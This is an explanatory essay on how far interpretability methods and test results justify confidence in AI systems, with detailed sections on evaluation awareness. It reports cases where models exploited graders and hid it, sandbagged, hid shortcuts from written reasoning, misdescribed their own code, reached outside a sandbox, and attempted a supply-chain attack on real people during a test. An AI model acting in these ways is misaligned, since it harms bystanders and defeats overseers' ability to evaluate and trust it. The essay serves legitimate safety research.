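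A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which training makes as small as possible:

*L* = average of [ ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁ ]

Here **x** is a list of activations from the model, and **z** is a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, which the SAE calculates from **x**. The SAE rebuilds the activations as **x̂** by multiplying each strength by that feature's direction, then adding the results and a constant. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that sum.

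Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 4), and an SAE has three available directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activations exactly using either the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone, with strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

The single feature is the better answer if the model uses it. But if the model stored two separate things, such as the colour of the fruit and the brightness of the lamps, the SAE has merged them. The objective rewards short, accurate descriptions, and researchers have to hope that these are also the true ones, as people do when they apply Occam's razor to theories.

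Korznikov and colleagues' sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active, or have a language model write the label.

### Checks against random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it and then use the description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activate it.

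In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. But scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word new random input numbers every time it appeared. A high score therefore shows that a feature corresponds to something regular, but the model may not have learned that regularity.

Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on a random network could still be correctly describing structure that comes from the text. Text is sparse, since any given word or topic is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. They also found a measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. In later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider range of words, while in the random networks most still responded to one or a few. SAEs seem to detect something that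 training produced, but the usual scores don't measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues followed this up in 2026 by testing SAEs on data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, built artificial activations from about 20 of them at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

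In an easier version where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, a similar method, recovered three out of 3,200. The reconstruction error gives little indication of whether the technique has found nearly all the features or almost none. Researchers can't check this directly on a real model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

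| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is weaker than it looks, because the partly random SAEs still learned a good deal. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature that was initially at right angles to it. The comparison shows that these four scores alone are little evidence that an SAE has found real features, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs find none.

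### Whether the features are useful

Testing whether SAEs help with a practical task avoids the argument about true features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used a kind of trick absent from the training examples. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

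Ordinary linear probes did better and were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues applied them to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

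The team cut back its basic research on SAEs because of this and similar findings elsewhere, but it didn't conclude that SAEs were useless. They had exposed a flaw in the team's own data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting details, such as ending in a bracket, that a probe could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reported that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well.

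*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) probably gives the best defence of SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks they are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. This is a reasonable role for an instrument. It also means that a feature with a plausible label is a hypothesis that the engineer still needs to test with an intervention or a new kind of input.

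### Circuit tracing

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, but many behaviours come from parts that work together across layers. Researchers call such a group of connected parts a circuit.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious recent method, developed at Anthropic. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process it. The method begins by training a substitute for the neuron layers. The substitute is like an SAE, except that it predicts the neuron layers' outputs from their inputs, and each of its features can contribute to every later layer. Training again penalizes both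 reconstruction error and the use of many features.

When the researchers put the substitute into a small 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right without being very sure. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that make the two match exactly, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values.

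One feature's influence on another is then its strength times the weight of the connection between them, so a feature with strength 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. A graph of all these contributions can have millions of connections. A program removes the least important parts, and the smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and still explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

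Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital, or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both routes. To check the first, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento".

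This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, because the tests could have contradicted the graph's prediction and the researchers labeled the features before running them. Some of their other checks are weaker. They explain that their technique holds earlier activations fixed during an intervention, which forces certain internal effects to agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

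Even a successful intervention may not confirm every step. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small logical network whose workings were already known. Suppose such a network computes Q from P in one layer and then R from Q in the next. A feature in Anthropic's substitute can write to all later layers, so one feature for P can produce both Q and R directly. Using one feature instead of two also lowers the penalty. The graph then matches the network's behaviour but leaves out the step from Q to R. The post also reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models. Anthropic's team has acknowledged this possibility and therefore tests graphs on the original model.

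The method has improved quickly in at least one respect. The first version couldn't explain why attention moved information from one word to another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

### From one example to a general claim

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed how the next line ended, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

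"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems studied. It also reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper calls its cases existence proofs and warns that the sample is biased towards what its tools can detect. This description is fair, because the poem example shows that one model can plan a rhyme but doesn't measure how often models do.

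Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits that resemble the ones in Haiku. Ma and Rui found a dependence on the line break in only one of the models they patched. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard that requires the planned word to also influence the words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, for example by writing "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" is coming. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

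Researchers have now tested the same claim in several ways and in different models, and have narrowed it as a result. A reliable method of inquiry should work this way. The narrowing also suggests how much a reader should discount a striking circuit found in only one model.

Circuits can be unstable even within one model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes evidence that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones, such as paraphrased prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. It proposes a way to guarantee stability. Without such a check, an engineer can't tell whether a circuit describes the behaviour or just the prompts used to find it.

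### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. When both inputs are 1, the first method's intermediate results are "yes" and "no" and the second's are "no" and "no", but both methods give a final answer of 0.

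The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when intervened on. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

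Philosophers who worry about unconceived alternatives usually have to argue from history that they exist, but Méloux and colleagues could count the alternative explanations for the smaller systems they studied. Nguyen makes a similar point about larger systems, where several explanations may fit the same behaviour and researchers propose many of them only after seeing that behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of a good explanation answers part of this. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. The 85 circuits passed a test of outputs alone, so many might fail the stricter standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single underlying explanation, and they require explanations to be causal and falsifiable,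 which rules out those that are merely plausible.

But the 159 matches had already passed a test with interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this test was too lenient because it let a researcher ignore parts of the network, and that a better test would require the researcher to account for every state or justify leaving it out. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the matches to one either.

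It is hard to say how far the result applies to large models. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. The number fell when one network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four. A language model is far larger than these networks and has far more to learn, so the first trend suggests it would have more explanations and the second suggests fewer. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

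One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. This is good enough for the tomato grower as long as the rival explanations agree about next spring's crop. If one implies that the sorter will accept yellow tomatoes and another implies that it won't, the grower needs to know which is right, and can test the sorter with a yellow tomato. The greater danger is a rival explanation that hasn't been proposed yet and whose predictions differ only in untested situations.

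Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand the methods networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture were false, people would be in the position of Hooker and Hooker's imaginary Newton, faced with hundreds of pages of numerical relationships.

### Looking for behaviour that someone has hidden

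If interpretability is a reliable method, people who use it should get right answers more often than people who don't. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

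This was an achievement, because the teams didn't know the answer and could have been wrong. But it involved only one model, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the secret. Marks and colleagues also used techniques that don't require access to the model's insides, such as having it write the user's next message, so three successes out of four don't show how much looking inside contributed.

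Sheshadri and colleagues built a version that anyone can repeat. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and used two methods to train models to show each one. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with one set of tools at a time and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

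The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, and needed no access to the target's activations. The interpretability tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

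Interpretability did help in some cases. On one version of a model that was hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs without a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and eight of 16 with one. With either of two tools that worked from outside the model, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

A defender of looking inside models can argue that the agent was at fault, not the tools. In one case, the SAE turned up a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent didn't follow it up. Sheshadri and colleagues agree that better agents may narrow the gap. But they also think their models may be unusually easy to interpret, because training a chosen behaviour into a model leaves clear traces, and the tools that work from outside still did better. Tests from outside don't always suffice,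 though. In a different exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, outside access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Developers have also used interpretability to assess new models before release. Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, and they could examine its behaviour again.

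This was useful in a real assessment and used about the simplest technique available. Nanda says attempts at fuller reverse engineering contributed nothing to it. The result needs careful interpretation, because adding or subtracting a direction can have side effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misbehaviour they had never learned, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. An engineer who sees a model misbehave under steering has to check that the steering didn't cause it.

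### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is much easier than tracing circuits, and it can reveal intentions that the answer alone wouldn't. But it may not describe the calculation that led to the answer. *What's the plan?* cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote plausible arguments for those answers without mentioning the nudge. Later research found the same in newer reasoning models.

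Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which engineers accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

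A made-up case shows how this can mislead. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 40 tasks out of 100 and mentions it on 36 of them. After the penalty, it takes 38 shortcuts and mentions 20. Someone reading its reasoning would see shortcuts fall by 44%, when they actually fell by 5%. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and not mentioning them was easier.

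Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties makes the reasoning better evidence, but it is still incomplete, since Turpin and colleagues found that models can leave out what influenced them even without a penalty. Written reasoning is therefore much more useful for revealing problems than for ruling them out. To learn how well it rules them out, researchers need another way to detect what the model did.

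### Whether interpretability explains recent gains

None of the large gains in training efficiency came from looking inside a model. Nguyen lists some practical uses of interpretability, including correcting facts a model has stored and diagnosing coding errors, but these are repairs to finished models.

The clearest improvement from looking inside models in the work described here is small. DeepMind's SAEs revealed formatting differences in the team's data, and removing those differences improved the detector, though simpler tools might have found them too.

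Circuit tracing is not well suited to explaining why a new model solves problems that the last one couldn't, because it describes one model's response to one prompt. Researchers would have to compare the two models and show that some internal difference accounts for the change over many prompts. Liu and colleagues did something like this with their orbit-predicting networks, but they had Newton's and Kepler's laws to guide them.

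For language models, the nearest equivalent is to compare activations before and after further training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave such comparisons to an AI agent, which identified the subject of the training much better than agents that could only question the model. This works for narrow training on a single subject, but a company's newest model differs from its predecessor in thousands of ways at once. Knowing what a model was trained on is also not enough to explain why it became more capable.

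Simon and colleagues hope that interpretability will become the biology of deep learning, alongside a physics of training. It already resembles biology in that its tools have improved over the past few years and it has a growing collection of well-studied examples. Its most reliable results are about particular mechanisms in particular models, confirmed by interventions that could have shown them to be wrong. An engineer can use such a result to show that this sorter depends on redness, but ruling out every other dependence would require a far more complete account than anyone has given of a large network.

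## Whether test results justify confidence in a new system

Since nobody can yet list everything a large network depends on, people who have to decide whether to use one rely mostly on how it did in tests. The tomato grower reasons this way: the sorter was right about 97% of the held-out photographs, so it should be right about roughly 97% of the next crop. With its assumptions written in, the inference is:

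1. In tests, the system behaved acceptably, or failed at something dangerous that people don't want it to be able to do.
2. The tests resemble the conditions of use.
3. The system behaves in tests as it would in the same situation outside them.
4. The testers drew out its full ability.
5. Therefore, it will behave acceptably in use, or will be unable to do the dangerous thing.

Assumption 4 matters mostly for claims about what a system can't do. A grower won't mind if the sorter does better in the greenhouse than it did in testing. But if testers conclude that a chatbot can't plan a cyberattack, and a user with more money or a better prompt gets it to plan one, the mistake could be serious.

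### What a clean record allows

Suppose all the assumptions hold and a system gets through 3,000 representative tests without a single serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore where

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

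The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/*n* the rule of three.

A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. Testers would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to ten failures in ten million uses.

The number of tests can also be misleading. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios with 100 attempts at each, and failure depends mainly on the scenario, the testers have effectively sampled only 30 cases. Even if the system passes every test, it could still fail in about 10% of scenarios. Similarly, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its tests. But AISI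 had tried only a limited number of scenarios, so it would not conclude that the models never do so.

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) distinguishes statistical uncertainty, where the distribution of the errors is known, from systematic uncertainty, which includes everything else, such as an unrepresentative choice of tests. The rule of three covers only statistical uncertainty. People can estimate systematic uncertainty only by making further assumptions, and Scorzato argues that no amount of testing can fully justify those assumptions. This is a problem for all of science. Physicists, for example, tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before finding where they fail. But Scorzato thinks the reliability of deep networks is harder to judge because they are so complex.

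### 271 million miles and a construction closure

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has an unusually long real-world record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, or 82% fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

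Waymo estimated the human crash rate from police reports, with a 32% correction because people don't always report minor crashes. But an independent study supports the result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's advantage varied a lot by city. Its rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

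On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. California barred the company from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. The company said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

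These failures don't refute Waymo's safety record, because they happened on freeways and Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The comparison also counts crashes, so a car that drives among construction workers without hitting anyone doesn't affect the figure. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related criticism before the November incidents. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), he argues that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases and minor incidents seem less important.

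When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had recently said that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity in particular (Baron reports both remarks in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Knowing which conditions were likely to cause trouble didn't prevent it. After failures in the spring of 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The state's motor vehicle department stressed that similar failures in November came after those corrections, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo presumably tested the corrections before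 putting passengers back on freeways, so those tests must have missed something about the November closure.

Even on city streets, Waymo's 271 million miles are not yet enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. By the rule of three, a record with no fatal crashes over that distance would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so at that rate they would have about 33,000 fatal crashes annually.

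A change of conditions sometimes reduces a system's performance only slightly. The cancer network that Pizzochero and Ratti trained did almost as well at a second hospital, but they could only have learned this by testing it there.

### Systems that recognise tests

Unlike the tomato sorter, a language model can often distinguish a test from real use, because tests tend to contain contrived situations. This ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, weakens assumption 3 even if the test copies real use quite closely.

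In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 "would generally behave unusually well" once it had recognised a test, according to Anthropic (quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). This problem was more common by late 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested, or how often considering the possibility changed what it did.

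According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says this suspicion makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world.

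To correct for evaluation awareness, testers would need to know how much it changes a model's behaviour, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for saying little about either. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of awareness in transcripts of its audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked such signs to a real choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But these figures don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

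peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an added line announcing that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days with a single added line and calls the results very tentative. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, though, the true effect of awareness may be larger.

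A gap like this could badly mislead testers. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it takes a situation for a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If *s* is the share of situations it takes for tests, then

cheating rate = 7% × *s* + 34% × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 90% in the laboratory and 10% in real use, testers will measure a rate of 9.7%, but users will experience a rate of 31.3%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 9.7% more precisely.

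A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The targets were real people with no connection to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. Thinking that nothing was real seems to have made the model behave worse, but it doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

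Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because bad behaviour in a test the model has recognised at least shows that it can behave badly, and testers can't safely assume that it would do better outside the test. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence, since testers learn little from it about how the model behaves elsewhere.

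### Abilities that testers miss

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the testers didn't get it to with the tools and budget they had. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI limited models to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to make comparisons fair, though it has used up to 100 million in other experiments. AISI warned that the lower limit understates what the newest models can do. Scores under such a limit are useful for ranking models but don't show the most that each can do.

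Tools and practice can improve a model's performance. Web search helped GPT-6 Astra on Chandra and colleagues' physics problems, and practice helped Qwen's base model in mathematics. But GLM 5.3 did worse on the physics problems with web search, so testers may have to try several set-ups to find the one that works best for a model.

The number of attempts also matters. In May 2026, a new version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even ten failures in a row would provide only limited reassurance, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt.

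Testers can allow for this by putting in more effort than they expect any user to. They can then defend a claim such as "this model cannot complete this network with 100 million tokens and these tools". This approach fails if a model underperforms on purpose, and the exercise by Taylor and colleagues showed that people may be unable to detect that from outside.

### What developers can forecast before training

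Engineers can predict some things about a new model before training it. Suppose an engineer trains models with one million, ten million and 100 million weights, and their losses above the unavoidable minimum are 1.00, 0.79 and 0.63. Each tenfold increase in size cuts this excess loss by about a fifth, so a model with a billion weights should have an excess loss of about 0.50. Scaling laws give fairly good forecasts of this kind as long as the training method stays the same.

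But users care about what a system can do, and a smooth improvement in prediction can produce an abrupt improvement on a task. For example, if a job has 50 steps that must all be right, a small improvement on each step can make the system much more likely to complete the job.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

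If an engineer forecasts that a model will succeed at each step of a task 98% of the time, and the true rate is 99%, that small error compounds over many steps into a large error in the forecast for the whole task. Real tasks are even harder to forecast, because models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and because training after pretraining adds abilities that the pretraining loss doesn't reflect, as it did for OpenAI's o1.

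Forecasts that extend a trend across models can also be wrong. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' performance on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, Shah reports, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the newest models had exceeded even that trend. Performance would multiply by 2.8 over a year at the November rate and by 5.9 at the revised rate.

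Developers have been surprised as well. Mowshowitz's post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it happened. Anthropic had also described an earlier rise on its capability index as a one-time jump. With Mythos 5.2's score included, it now thinks the trend is better described as having steepened. The few scores available before then were consistent with both descriptions.

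Nguyen gives a general reason to expect such surprises. Researchers know some dependable regularities, such as that more compute tends to help and that a network retrained on new data tends to forget what it learned from the old. But these mostly hold in settings close to the ones where researchers found them. Deep learning has few theories that apply as far beyond the original observations as the theory of gravity, which lets physicists calculate the moon's orbit from measurements made on the ground.

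### Carrying evidence to the next model

Developers release new models every few months and can't gather years of experience with each one, so they also rely on how earlier models behaved. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview, lists experience with prior models as part of its evidence.

An earlier model's record could greatly strengthen the case for a new one. Suppose a new model passes 3,000 tests without a serious failure, which puts an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. If its predecessor went through 300,000 representative uses without a serious failure, and the two models are alike in the relevant way, the tester can pool the records and lower the limit to 0.001%. Nearly all the extra confidence depends on the assumption that the models are alike, which the tests don't establish.

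Successive models can differ sharply in the behaviours that safety testers study. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A tester who used Mythos 5's rate to predict Mythos 5.2's would have overestimated it more than twelvefold. The drop may come from better training, but Mythos 5.2 was also the most suspicious of being tested and may have behaved differently for that reason. The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

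Models trained at about the same time by different companies or teams can also differ. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers. Different models may therefore fail in similar ways but at different rates, which makes past failures a better guide to what testers should look for than to how often they will find it.

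General claims about "current models" can go out of date very quickly. For example, peralice wrote that models did not change their cheating behavior when they were plainly in a test, but Fable 5.2, released four days later, did.

Anthropic now often argues that a new model is safe by describing how it differs from the last one. Mowshowitz thinks this is mostly unavoidable with such frequent releases, but worries that developers will dismiss each small change and keep repeating an argument after it stops being believable. Increases in risk that look small one at a time can compound into a large one. If each model is 1.5 times as risky as the one before, the risk after five steps is 7.6 times as high. A developer could guard against this by occasionally rebuilding the safety case from the beginning, or by saying in advance what total change would overturn it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic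 often doesn't say which results would have changed its mind.

Comparison with a reference model has a similar weakness. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be roughly as capable as Mythos, which had not reached the danger thresholds, so it treated Opus 5 as below them too. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz finds this sensible, but any mistake about Mythos would carry over to Opus 5.

### When a later test changes the verdict on an existing model

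Wray expects scientists to keep inventing methods whose results current theories can't accommodate. People can already look for cases in which later evidence changed beliefs about an unchanged AI model.

Selected organisations already had access to Mythos 5 when AISI's test in July showed that it would attack real people. In a separate set of four incidents, Claude models were told they were working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet without the testers' knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that, after these disclosures, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

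Both discoveries came from familiar kinds of tests applied to situations that earlier tests hadn't included. The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits Wray's argument better. After Anthropic saw how often that model recognised its tests, it suggested that earlier Claude models might also have recognised the fiction and played along. The old results hadn't changed, but testers now had another explanation for the good ones, much as the engineer did after a colleague proposed that the sorter might detect only redness.

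Closer study can reverse a conclusion within days. In peralice's first run of a larger set of tests, Fable 5.2 seemed hardly ever to cheat, and the few cases that the automatic grader flagged looked like grader errors. When peralice read those cases more carefully, they found that the grader was right and that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

Sometimes a new check confirms what people believed, as Park would expect. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched its old test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. It isn't fully independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model, but it gives some reason to think that there weren't many more such incidents that had gone unnoticed.

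Wray's scientific examples took centuries, while these took months. A developer releasing a model in 2026 can't wait for the methods of 2030, but can reasonably expect some of today's test results to look different by next year.

### Confidence without a theory

Defenders of testing can point out that doctors use drugs without fully understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition and dose after trials on progressively larger groups of patients, and they keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards. This process gives people good reason to have limited confidence in the drug.

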